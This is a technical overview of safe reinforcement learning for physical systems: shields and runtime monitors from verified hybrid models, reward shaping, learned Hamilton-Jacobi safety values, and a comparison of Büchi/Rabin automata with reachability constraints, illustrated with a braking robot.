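### From a proof to a runtime check

The controller's test can also constrain a learner. Before each action, a monitor evaluates the formula at the measured position and speed. If the test fails, a fallback action, here braking, replaces the learner's choice. The monitor only has to do some arithmetic because the harder reasoning was already done in the proof. The ModelPlex tool derives such monitors from verified models, and Nathan Fulton and André Platzer used them in 2018 to restrict reinforcement learners.

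A fixed monitor has to assume the worst about anything the designer doesn't know. Feng and colleagues let it learn. Their models contain unknown quantities, such as the strength of the brakes or the slope of the track, and the monitor uses bounds on these quantities that tighten as measurements arrive. Averaging $n$ independent measurements with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a bound with a margin of

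$$\frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $z_\varepsilon$ is the number of standard deviations that the noise exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the robot's braking strength is unknown, $\sigma$ is 0.1 m/s², and the designer accepts a one-in-a-million risk of a wrong bound. A single measurement of 1 m/s² gives a lower bound of only 0.52 m/s², so the monitor must end cruising at about 7.2 m. An average of 1 m/s² over 25 measurements raises the bound to 0.90 m/s², which allows cruising up to about 8.8 m.

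Each new statistical bound uses up part of a total safety budget. Feng and colleagues prove that if the model is right, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the total budget. The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to combine measurements, but it must make these decisions without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could measure repeatedly and keep only the most favourable result.

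The evaluation covered four tasks, one of them in two versions. The table gives averages over three training runs, with crashes counted during training. No shielded agent crashed during or after training.

| Task | Crashes without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train, irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
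| Train, regular tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

In the bridge task, the robot can see the bridge only from nearby and with its lamp on. It never learned to cross under the fixed shield, but under the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Shielding took less than 15% of the training time in every task. The tasks required 32 proofs, of which 27 needed little or no human help, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

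### A shield on a grid of cells

A shield for a continuous system can be built without starting from a hand-made proof. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) divides the state space into rectangular cells, treats the cells as the states of a finite game, and then applies the same method used for finite models.

An action counts as safe in a cell only if it is safe everywhere in the cell, so the analysis loses precision at every step. Suppose the braking robot's position is known only to the nearest 1 m cell. During braking, each half-second step spreads the possible positions over part of another cell, and the game then treats that whole cell as reachable. After four steps, the computed stopping point can be 2 m too far, and the shield allows cruising only at positions below 7 m. With 10 cm cells, the limit rises to 8.8 m.

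Uppaal Coshy estimates which cells an action can lead to by simulating the action from regularly spaced points in each cell. This works for almost any model that the simulator can run, including ones with random effects. But the simulations can miss a possible outcome, so the resulting shield is not guaranteed to be safe.

The main example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep moving. Every 0.1 s the player can try to hit the ball, which works only when it is at least 4 m up, and each attempt incurs a penalty. A learner trained only to minimize penalties never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs of 120 s. Under the shield, the learner made about 35 attempts per run, and the ball never came to rest in 10,000 runs. With 99% confidence, this rules out a failure rate above about 0.05% per run. A day contains 720 periods of 120 s, so at that upper limit the ball would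 have a 32% chance of stopping within a day.

The shield for the ball had 1.43 million cells and took 218 s to compute. Merging neighbouring cells with the same allowed actions reduced it to 2,972 regions. The same step reduced the shield for a voltage converter from 136,800 cells to 571 regions. Having fewer regions makes a shield easier to store on a small device.

### Correcting the action or shaping the reward

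If actions are numbers, the supervisor can make a smaller correction than a full fallback. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) describes projection, which replaces the agent's choice with the closest safe action.

Suppose the robot can choose any acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² and wants to cruise at 9.5 m and 2 m/s. With acceleration $a$ for half a second followed by full braking, it stops at

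$$12.5 + 1.125a + 0.125a^2 \text{ metres}.$$

This is at most 12 if $a$ is at most about −0.47, so projection makes the robot brake at 0.47 m/s², whereas replacement would brake at the full 1 m/s². The gentler correction isn't always better for the task; Jin and colleagues cite a benchmark in which replacement performed best. Replacement is also often the easiest to implement.

The verified model can also supply a reward. Qian and Mitsch, in *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning*, convert the monitor's formula into a number. An inequality $\theta \ge 0$ becomes the value $\theta$, "and" becomes a minimum, and "or" becomes a maximum. For the robot's cruising rule, $\theta = 9 - x$, so deciding to cruise at 10 m gives −1. In the basic scheme, the agent receives this number as a penalty only when it breaks the rule, because a bonus for staying far inside the limits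 could make it too cautious.

One option is to cube the penalty, which turns −2 into −8 but also turns −0.1 into −0.001, so small violations are penalized less. A version for speed limits avoids this by taking the cube root of violations below 1.

In a driving simulation with changing speed limits, agents trained with the basic scheme converged after 1,250 epochs, compared with 3,000 for a hand-designed reward. Some still drove too fast where the next limit was lower than the current one. The proof doesn't apply to the trained agent, because the reward only discourages what a monitor would block. Qian and Mitsch suggest adding a shield.

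### Learning the safety value

A neural network can estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value from experience where a grid would be too large. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains one network to estimate $Q$ for safety and another to estimate future reward. If the estimated $V$ is at most 0, the policy learns to choose high-reward actions from those the safety network estimates to be safe. Otherwise, it learns to reduce the worst future violation.

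Safe actions can form separate groups. A drone may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, but the average of the two routes leads into it. Li and colleagues therefore use a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action step by step and can keep both routes available.

The safety network learns a discounted version of the recursion,

$$Q(z, a) = (1 - \gamma)\,h(z) + \gamma \max\{h(z),\, V(F(z, a))\},$$

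because repeated updates of this version converge. Discounting makes distant danger look smaller. If the braking robot cruises at 9.5 m, it will stop half a metre past the edge, so the true value is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value is about −0.12, which would classify the action as safe. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is about 0.43.

On three aircraft-control tasks, the method had the best or nearly the best task performance. On the two harder ones, a nine-variable drone and a 16-variable model of an F-16, its predictions that a state was safe were correct more often than any other method's. On the easiest task, it was the most cautious method, and one competitor predicted safety more accurately. On two standard tasks with speed limits, it averaged 0.5 and 0.0 violating steps per episode over five training runs, while the other methods averaged between 6.5 and 392.

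### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply only to the model. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s², its braking distance grows to 2.5 m, and a robot that correctly follows the 9 m rule may not stop until 12.5 m. The 10,000 runs of the bouncing ball can't reveal such an error because they use the same model as the shield.

Feng and colleagues respond by putting the uncertainty into the model, so that the proof covers every braking strength within the current bounds. This works for a train on unknown slopes if the slope's effect changes by no more than a known amount per metre. The designer has to choose that limit, and a sudden patch of oil would violate it. Feng and colleagues argue that such assumptions are at least easier to check than those behind Gaussian processes, a common statistical method for learning unknown dynamics.

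A learned safety value has errors. Li and colleagues prove that if the network's estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, accepting only actions with an estimated $Q$ of at most $-\varepsilon$ excludes every unsafe action. With an error of up to 0.3 m, the robot would accept "cruise" only where the network predicts at least 0.3 m to spare. But nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a network that is still learning, and the experiments used a margin of 0. The analysis also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and Li and colleagues leave random or hostile disturbances to future work.

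### When there are too many variables

With 100 values per variable, a grid for the 16-variable aircraft would need $10^{32}$ cells. Merging cells afterwards doesn't help, because the tool has to compute the full grid first.

Better coordinates can reduce the number of cells needed. Between bounces and hits, the ball's energy stays constant but its height changes. When Brorholt and colleagues replaced height with energy, 1,300 cells were enough and the computation took 5 s. They also let the user leave out variables that don't affect safety, though a wrong choice can make the shield unsafe. *Divide and Conquer* reduces the computation needed for reachable sets by splitting the variables into groups and working in the smaller space of each group.

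A proof in differential dynamic logic doesn't require a grid, so the effort involved depends more on how hard the argument is than on how finely the state is measured. The work shifts from the computer to the person who has to find an invariant. Li and colleagues' network requires neither a grid nor an invariant, and it could handle the F-16, but only tests support its safety.

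## The two kinds of constraint compared on one task

A Büchi or Rabin automaton encodes a requirement by accepting or rejecting histories, and it contains no information about what the robot can do. A hybrid automaton encodes a system that generates histories, and on its own it does not accept or reject any of them. A designer who gives the two-station task to a drone can keep the three-state Büchi automaton, because it depends only on the labels, but needs a new hybrid automaton. If the task changes and the robot stays the same, the designer can keep the hybrid automaton but needs a new Büchi automaton.

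Nondeterminism also has opposite meanings in the two. A Büchi automaton accepts a word if at least one of its runs is accepting, so its choices are guesses. A hybrid automaton's choices are things that might happen, and the system is safe only if every run is. (The split is a matter of use more than of mathematics. Bresolin (2013), in *HyLTL*, translates a requirement into a hybrid automaton with a Büchi condition.)

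Neither kind of automaton constrains a learner by itself, so a fair comparison must include what the designer adds. A Büchi or Rabin automaton expresses an omega-regular requirement, and the designer pairs it with an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. The goal is a policy whose probability of satisfying the requirement approaches the maximum. A hybrid automaton models the system, and the designer adds a set of unsafe states. The goal is then a proof that no run reaches that set.

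### The robot's task in both packages

The two stations are in a corridor, with D at 0 m and P at 8 m. There are stairs at −4 m and 12 m. The robot's top speed is 2 m/s and it brakes at 1 m/s², so on a fast crossing it should start braking at 6 m to stop at P, and it falls if it starts after 10 m. Suppose that on one fast crossing in ten, its controller hangs at the 6 m mark for 2 to 2.5 seconds.

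In the first package, a crossing is a single step. The formula covers the whole task, including the endless alternation. With a sound reward and enough experience, the robot learns to always go slow, but it falls many times while learning, and no fixed number of crossings guarantees the result. Its model leaves out speed, distance and the hanging controller, so it never learns why "fast" fails and can't discover a third way of crossing.

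The second package starts from those quantities. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved essentially the same stopping rule for ground robots as Feng and colleagues later used for trains. With braking $b$, maximum acceleration $A$ and at most $\varepsilon$ seconds between decisions, a robot at speed $v$ may keep driving if its distance to the obstacle is more than

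$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{A}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right).$$

The first term is the braking distance, and the second allows for the delay before the next decision. For a robot that cruises at 2 m/s and decides every half second, the formula gives 3 m, which corresponds to the 9 m rule from the braking example.

To cover the hang, the designer sets $\varepsilon$ to 2.5. The required distance is then 7 m at 2 m/s, but about 3.9 m at 1.25 m/s. P is 4 m from the stairs, so a robot that cruises at 1.25 m/s can drive to P and still stop in time if the controller hangs there. The proof holds for all values of $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$, so the designer only has to substitute the numbers. The MDP could not represent this safe crossing speed.

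However, the proof does not require the robot to cross. As Mitsch and colleagues point out, a controller that never moves the robot is safe. A robot that stands at D forever satisfies the reachability constraint but violates $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ because it never visits P.

They also proved some theorems about progress. In one, at least one run of the model enters a region around a waypoint, and no run overshoots it. That shows the robot can arrive, but not that it will. A stricter theorem covers every run and replaces "eventually" with a deadline $T$, which must satisfy

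$$T > \frac{V_g - v}{A} + \frac{p_g - \Delta - p}{V_g} + \frac{V_g}{b} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $p$ is the robot's position, $V_g$ is the speed at which it approaches the goal, and the goal region extends $\Delta$ on either side of $p_g$. The four terms allow time to speed up, drive, brake and react. For the trip from D to P, with $A = b = V_g = 1$, $\Delta = 0.6$ and the ordinary half-second delay, any deadline above 9.9 seconds is enough.

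If the robot can turn round at each station, one such proof for each direction would guarantee a round trip about every 20 seconds, not counting the turns. Repeating that trip forever satisfies $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$. So the reachability package can guarantee the full task through a stricter requirement with a time limit. But the robot can then no longer brake whenever it likes, and the corridor has to stay clear. In their theorem about crossing an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because an obstacle that parks in the way makes arrival impossible.

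### The comparison

The table gives the usual case for each package, with the main exceptions in the last column.

| | Omega-automaton and unknown MDP | Hybrid automaton and unsafe set | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | all omega-regular properties, including endless alternation | "never reach a bad state", sometimes "reach a target in time" | proofs of recurrence for some hybrid systems |
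| Time and quantities | steps and true-or-false labels | real time, positions, speeds | MDPs in continuous time |
| Needed beforehand | a formula and correct labels | a model that covers everything the system might do | models learned from data, with error margins |
| Guarantee | best probability, in the limit | certainty, if the model is right | known MDPs; hybrid models with probabilities |
| During learning | no protection | protection from the first step | shields built from temporal logic |
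| Cost | automata up to doubly exponential in the formula, then many samples | undecidable in general, and steep in the number of variables | decidable classes; bounded time |
| Typical failure | a rare accident that training never showed | a robot that does nothing, or a danger missing from the model | |

### Properties and time

An omega-automaton can express safety as well as recurrence, so Büchi and Rabin constraints cover more properties than reachability constraints where order and repetition matter. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues sort verification methods by the properties they support. Methods that replace the system with a finite abstraction can handle every omega-regular property, but the abstractions tend to become extremely large. Reachability methods mostly handle "obligation" properties, which combine "always" conditions with "at least once" conditions and do not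 include the robot's alternation.

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) lists five standard tasks for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, all with a final time. It combines them into a single task, which is to reach a target by the final time, or be in a given set at that time, while respecting a constraint until then. Tasks can also be chained when one starts at the fixed time another ends. To plan "be at P after 10 seconds, then be back at D by 20", one first computes the value function of the return trip and then uses it as the end condition for the outward trip. This works for any finite timetable, but each additional visit needs another computation.

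Most approaches to verifying hybrid systems likewise concentrate on safety and reachability, as Battista and Tonetta observe in *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, which offers an automated method for recurrence and other liveness properties. Although narrower, the reachability package is more precise in one respect, because its unsafe set can be $x + v^2/2 > 12$, which mixes position and speed. An omega-automaton can use that condition only after someone has turned it into a proposition.

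The two packages differ most in how they treat time. An omega-automaton measures time in steps, and so do the rewards derived from it. *Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular Specifications on Continuous-Time MDP* (Falah, Guha and Trivedi, 2023) points out that existing translations from specifications to rewards don't apply when actions take varying amounts of real time. In the paper's environments, each action's duration is exponentially distributed. If a crossing takes 10 seconds on average, it takes more than 30 seconds with probability $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

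With real durations, a Büchi condition can naturally be read in two ways. The agent can maximise the probability of visiting the good states infinitely often, or the long-run average time it spends in them. Falah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a Mars mission that poses much the same choice as the two-station robot. One action is safe but may waste time in an uninteresting zone, while the other usually leads straight to a zone worth exploring but sometimes into a crevasse. The safe action is right for a single rover, however small the risk, but the risky one gives more time in the good zones for a fleet of drones whose operator can accept losing a few. The two readings need different rewards, so the designer has to decide which one the formula is meant to express.

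Even this version treats time as a random wait. It contains no position or speed, so it could not have produced the limit of 1.25 m/s.

### Knowledge and guarantees

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify rewards from temporal-logic automata as soft constraints, whose main advantage is that they need no explicit model of the agent or its environment. Hard guarantees require a model that covers all possible safety-relevant behavior of the real system. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply when no such model is available.

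Data can fill part of this gap. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a method that trains a neural network to predict the system's motion, then adds error margins using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets the margins according to how wrong the predictions were on other data. Reachability analysis with these margins shows whether the system is likely to stay safe for a fixed number of steps, at a confidence level chosen in advance. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for unlimited time, but it doesn't require a hand-written model of the physics.

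The kind of guarantee depends more on whether the model is known than on the kind of automaton. If the transition probabilities of an MDP are known, the product construction gives the exact probability of satisfying the specification. That result is as certain, relative to its model, as a proof about a hybrid automaton. Hybrid models can also include chance. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* covers such models, including upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe region and methods for omega-regular properties.

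A probability bound like those in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) would suit a robot whose controller almost always recovers within 2.5 seconds but has no firm upper limit on recovery time. A hybrid model without probabilities would have to allow for a hang of any length, so no speed would be safe.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) calls learning and synthesis "mirror images". He describes learning as scalable but without guarantees, and synthesis as reliable but rigid. Synthesis in his sense includes building a policy from a temporal-logic formula and a known model. He is therefore distinguishing known environments from unknown ones, and omega-automata are used in both.

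### Protection during learning

An agent with soft constraints can try any action, and it is most dangerous early in training. A verified model can block unsafe actions from the first step. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and a list of allowed actions on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Training improved further when the agent paid a penalty each time the safety check intervened.

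A shield built from a temporal-logic formula and a finite model protects the agent in the same way, without a hybrid automaton. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software automatically generates a probabilistic model of a grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. For the two-station robot, such a shield would block "fast" and allow "slow". The hybrid model also allows the crossing at 1.25 m/s, so it restricts the robot less.

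### Cost and failure

A known, finite system without probabilities is the easy case. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) gives the standard method for checking that all its runs satisfy an LTL formula. One builds a Büchi automaton for the negated formula, combines it with the system and searches for an accepting run. The automaton can be exponential in the length of the formula, but the search takes time linear in the size of the combination. Adding probabilities and learning makes the task harder because it also requires suitable automata and experience to learn from.

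Reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. For rectangular automata, a time limit makes the problem decidable if no rate is negative. Infinitely many jumps can fit into a finite time, but Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues (2011) proved in *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* that, for these automata, any state reachable within the limit is also reachable with a bounded number of jumps. If rates can be both positive and negative, the problem stays undecidable even with the limit.

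This matters for the robot's full task. Its position increases on the way to P and decreases on the way back, so a rectangular model of the round trip falls outside the decidable class. A designer can get back inside it by recording the distance covered on the current trip, which never decreases, and resetting it at each turn. (Undecidability concerns the whole class, and a tool may still settle a small case like this one.)

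Another option is to accept a less exact answer. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) limits the number of jumps and the time between them, and allows a small numerical error $\delta$. The analysis shows either that the system is safe or that a disturbance of size $\delta$ could make it unsafe. For a robot that stops exactly at the edge of the stairs, it may well return the second answer, which is arguably more useful.

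The two packages also fail differently. A learner that has never experienced a rare accident gives no warning of it, and its reward may look excellent until the accident happens, whereas a failed reachability proof is visible before the robot moves. A successful proof can still mislead because, as Mitsch and colleagues note, verification cannot show that the model is realistic. They can only widen the model to cover more conditions. If the brakes may lose up to a fifth of their force, their formula requires 3.5 m instead of 3 m at 2 m/s, which covers a wet floor that reduces braking to 0.8 m/s². The wider model still omits any danger the designer didn't think of. A learner can react to such a danger if it survives the first encounter.

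### When each package fits

The omega-automaton approach suits tasks where the main difficulty is the order or repetition of events, the dynamics are unknown, and mistakes during training do little harm. Examples are a patrol with many stops and conditions, trained in a simulator, and an agent in a game. Krasowski and colleagues likewise see soft constraints as promising where unsafe actions cause no major damage. If the transition probabilities are already known and the state space is small, computing the policy directly is better than learning it.

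Reachability constraints suit machines with well-understood physics and few safety-relevant variables, where an accident must never happen. Examples are a train that has to stop before a signal and a robot arm that works next to people. These constraints are the better choice whenever training happens on the real machine. They work poorly where the danger is hard to express as a region of the state space, or where no one can bound how the environment will behave.

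The two-station robot belongs to both groups because its stairs require a braking proof and its round trips require a Büchi automaton. If its designer can provide only one, the choice should depend on how much harm a fall would do. A toy robot on a carpeted step can learn from its falls, but a hospital robot carrying medicine needs the braking proof first, even if it then spends some afternoons standing at D instead of making its round trips.

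## Checking temporal-logic requirements on continuous and hybrid systems

A designer who has a model of the robot's motion can check the stairs and the round trips together by running the requirement's automaton alongside the moving robot. A state of the combined system is a pair $(z, q)$, where $z$ gives the robot's mode, position and speed, and $q$ is the state of the automaton. Cohen and Belta (2021), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Approximate Optimal Control with Temporal Logic Specifications*, write such a combination as a single hybrid system. The automaton state $q$ has derivative 0 while the robot moves, and $q$ jumps when the robot enters the region required for the automaton's next transition.

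Every violation of a safety property takes the automaton to its trap state. The robot is therefore safe if the combined system can't reach a state with $q = \text{trap}$, and all the reachability tools apply. They can then also check rules that no region of positions can express. Suppose the robot must never visit P twice without going back to D in between. The position 8 m is then allowed on the first visit and forbidden on the second, but in the combined system the pair (8 m, "second visit") is an unsafe state.

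For $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}d$ and $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$, showing that the robot takes an accepting transition once is not enough, because it may never take another. In a finite system, finding a path from an accepting transition back to itself is enough, since the system can repeat that loop forever. But a continuous system may never return to exactly the same state. If D extends 0.6 m to either side of its centre and the robot stops 1 cm further from the centre on every trip, it reaches the station on about 60 trips and then misses it.

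Cohen and Belta avoid the difficulty by allowing only formulas that a finite history can satisfy, such as "reach D and then P". Battista and Tonetta point out that every LTL property can take the form $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}a$ on a system that combines the robot with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The designer then has to prove that the automaton eventually stops taking accepting transitions on every run.

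### A game on finitely many cells

The classical approach, which Cohen and Belta summarise, replaces the continuous system with a finite one. The designer divides the space into cells and lists, for each cell and action, every cell that could come next. Together with the requirement's automaton, this list defines a game with a Büchi or Rabin condition, in which an opponent picks the next cell. For a Büchi condition, an algorithm can find the winning states as follows:

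1. Start with $W$ as the set of all game states.
2. Find the states from which the agent can force an accepting transition into $W$ within finitely many steps.
3. Replace $W$ with the set just found and go back to step 2, until nothing changes.

From any state that remains, the agent can force an accepting transition that leads to another such state, so it can continue for ever.

A winning strategy also works on the real system, provided that the list includes every cell that could come next. But the agent can lose the game even when the real task is easy. Suppose the robot moves towards P at 0.6 m/s and decides every half second, covering 0.3 m per step. With 1 m cells, a step may leave it in the same cell or take it to the next one, so the list must include both. The opponent can pick "same cell" every time, so the robot never reaches P in the game, although the real robot leaves each cell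 after at most four steps.

This kind of error particularly affects checks of liveness properties, since staying in a safe cell violates no safety property. Using moves that exceed the cell size can prevent the error. Smaller cells also help, but they add to this approach's well-known computational burden.

If the motion is random, the errors add up over time. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) bounds the gap between the true probability of satisfying a formula within a fixed number of steps and the probability calculated from cells. The bound is proportional to the number of steps that remain. If it is 0.001 for one step, it is 0.1 for a hundred steps and 1 for a thousand, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A bound that grows this way is therefore not useful for a task that never ends.

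### Proving liveness from smaller facts

Battista and Tonetta also divide the space coarsely, but they make up for the lost detail by adding LTL formulas that they have proved to hold for the continuous system.

Their main example is a car that overtakes one stationary obstacle after another on a two-lane road. Let $x_1$ be its position relative to the next obstacle, $x_2$ its distance from the centre of the right lane, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two speeds. The car approaches until $x_1 = -50$, moves to the left lane, starts returning to the right lane at $x_1 = 60$, and turns to the next obstacle at $x_1 = 200$. In every mode $\dot v_1 = 10 - v_1$, so the forward speed settles at 10. The property to prove is

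$$\mathsf{G}\big(\mathit{approach} \to (\neg\mathit{bad}\ \mathsf{U}\ \mathit{return})\big),$$

where "bad" means hitting the obstacle or leaving the road. The method gets its facts from four sources:

- Reachable sets, which cover 10 units of time, show which regions the car passes through from a given starting region, and in what order.
- A barrier function shows that the car cannot leave a region while it stays in certain modes.
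- A Lyapunov-like function falls towards 0 while the car stays in certain modes. If the car never leaves those modes, it eventually leaves, for good, every region where the function stays above some positive number.
- A descent function keeps falling at some minimum rate, so the car cannot remain for ever in a region where the function has a lower bound.

One descent function of the kind the tool finds is $D = -x_1 - v_1$, for which $\dot D = -v_1 - (10 - v_1) = -10$.

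Reachable sets alone are not enough for the lane change, because at a speed of about 10 the car needs 11 units of time to get from $-50$ to 60, which is longer than the sets cover. The sets do show that the car settles near the centre of the left lane without touching anything. A barrier function then proves that it stays there for as long as the mode lasts. The mode cannot last forever, because $D$ cannot fall below about $-70$ when $x_1$ is at most 60 and $v_1$ is close to 10.

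The coarse finite model has a yes-or-no variable for each region and each mode. It rules out impossible combinations of these variables and moves between regions that don't touch, but little else. A model checker tests whether every run of this model that obeys the proved facts also has the desired property. If so, the hybrid system has the property too. Otherwise the result is "unknown", because the run that violates the property may not exist in the hybrid system.

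| System | Variables | Modes | Regions (added by hand) | LTL facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking car | 4 | 3 | 40 (0) | 153 | 6 minutes |
| Navigation across 25 zones | 4 | 25 | 37 (14) | 222 | 4.3 hours |
| Non-linear motion towards a circle | 2 | 1 | 13 (11) | 6 | 3 minutes |

For the car, the method proved the overtaking property. It also proved that the car never enters a bad state and that it begins a new approach infinitely often. In another test, with 30 modes, the method produced 1,223 facts about 169 regions. In a non-linear control problem, it could not prove that the system avoids a bad region, because the reachable sets were too imprecise.

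No test had more than four continuous variables. The method checks a controller already in the model, but it does not choose actions. The model must be polynomial, which rules out most neural-network policies as they stand.

### Scoring a run

Hamilton-Jacobi methods can choose the actions as well. They replace true and false with a robustness score, a number that is at least 0 when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it doesn't. (This reverses the sign of the safety value used earlier, where positive meant unsafe.) Each atomic proposition gets a function of the state. "Not" changes the sign, "and" takes the minimum and "or" the maximum. Over a run $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ the temporal operators become

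$$\mathsf{F}r:\ \max_t r(x_t), \qquad \mathsf{G}r:\ \min_t r(x_t), \qquad q\,\mathsf{U}\,r:\ \max_t \min\Big\{r(x_t),\ \min_{s<t} q(x_s)\Big\}.$$

In the corridor with P at 8 m and stairs at $-4$ m and 12 m, $p$ could have the score $0.6 - |x - 8|$ and $\neg s$ the score $\min\{12 - x,\ x + 4\}$. A robot that drives from D to the centre of P and stops scores 0.6 for $\mathsf{F}p \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg s$. If it overshoots to 11.9 m before turning back, it scores 0.1, its smallest distance from the stairs. The score for $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ depends only on the distant future, so a robot that visits P a million times and then parks at D and stays there scores $-7.4$.

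The value $V[\varphi](x)$ is the highest score for $\varphi$ that any sequence of actions can achieve from $x$.

### Splitting a formula's value

The score of a conjunction is the minimum of the two scores, but its value can be lower than the minimum of the two values. Suppose the only way to P crosses a wet floor that the robot must not touch. The robot can either reach P or stay off the wet floor, so both values are positive, but it can't do both, so the value of the conjunction is negative. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes splitting "reach the goal and never collide" into two subtasks. This split is harmless if a single policy has to solve both subtasks at once, but not if someone solves them separately and combines the answers.

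Sharpless, So and colleagues prove in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* that the values of many formulas can be split into simpler parts. The easiest case is $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}p$. One first computes $V[\mathsf{G}p]$, which measures how well the robot can stay at P from each state, and then uses it as the target of an ordinary reaching task.

If the robot must visit D and P once each, in either order, while staying off the stairs, let $v_d$ and $v_p$ be the values of safely visiting only D or only P. Then

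$$V[\mathsf{F}d \wedge \mathsf{F}p \wedge \mathsf{G}\neg s] = V\big[\neg s\ \mathsf{U}\ \big((d \wedge v_p) \vee (p \wedge v_d)\big)\big].$$

The robot has to reach one station at a point from which it can still safely visit the other. Repeating this step for $N$ targets in any order gives a graph of $2^N - 1$ values, or 1,023 for ten targets. If the order is fixed, the graph is a chain.

Endless tasks give a loop. For the two-station formula, let $V_P$ be the value when P comes next and $V_D$ the value when D comes next. Write $V^+(x)$ for the highest value among the states that the robot can reach from $x$ in one step, and $m(x)$ for the score of $\neg s$. Then

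$$V_P = \min\big\{m,\ \max\{\min\{p, V_D^+\},\ V_P^+\}\big\}, \qquad V_D = \min\big\{m,\ \max\{\min\{d, V_P^+\},\ V_D^+\}\big\}.$$

At each step the robot either is at its target and turns to the other one, or continues towards its target. In both cases, its distance from the stairs limits the score. These equations also have false solutions, such as setting both values to $-100$ everywhere when all the scores are higher. Sharpless and colleagues therefore use a discounted version with exactly one solution, which approaches the true value as the discount factor approaches 1.

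### A perfect value function and a goal postponed for ever

Even the exact value function does not guarantee a good policy. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) shows this with an example that has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. From either state, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 leads to state 1. The formula is "eventually reach state 1", which scores 1 if the agent reaches state 1 and 0 if it never does.

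Let $Q(x, a)$ be the best score available after taking action $a$ in state $x$. Action 1 takes the agent to state 1, so $Q = 1$. After action 0, the agent can still go to state 1 on the next step, so again $Q = 1$. A greedy policy picks any action with the highest $Q$, so it may pick either one. If it picks action 0 every time, it never reaches state 1 and scores 0, even though its $Q$ values are correct.

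The value shows only that the robot can still reach the goal, which remains true if it waits one more step. Ordinary discounting would favor earlier arrival, but it can also change which tasks look possible. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for a single target by discounting the score itself, which preserves its sign. With the sign convention used here and a discount rate of 0.1 per second, a score of 0.6 counts as 0.22 after 10 seconds and 0.08 after 20. Earlier arrival therefore scores higher, and the value is positive exactly where the robot can reach the target.

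The method of So and colleagues keeps the score unchanged and adds a timer to the state. The timer falls by 1 at every step, and the agent must reach the goal by the time the timer reaches 0. In state 0 with the timer at 1, action 1 scores 1, while action 0 scores 0 because it leaves the agent in state 0 with no time left to move. The two actions therefore no longer tie.

The timer starts at the shortest time in which some run achieves the best score. If the designer instead reset it to 10 at every step, the agent could again wait forever without penalty. Resetting it to the shortest sufficient time is safe and gives a policy that depends only on the current state. The proofs assume that scores take finitely many values, since otherwise the agent might always gain a little by waiting longer.

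Instead of using a timer, a policy can remember the lowest score of $q$ before the target. The score of $q\,\mathsf{U}\,r$ can never exceed that value, so the policy can move on as soon as continuing cannot improve the result. In one example, a policy with this memory finishes in two steps, while a policy that looks only at the current state takes four because it pursues a higher target score that can no longer raise the result. For endless tasks, the policy treats reaching each target as a separate task, completes them in turn, and then starts again.

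### What the automaton state remembers

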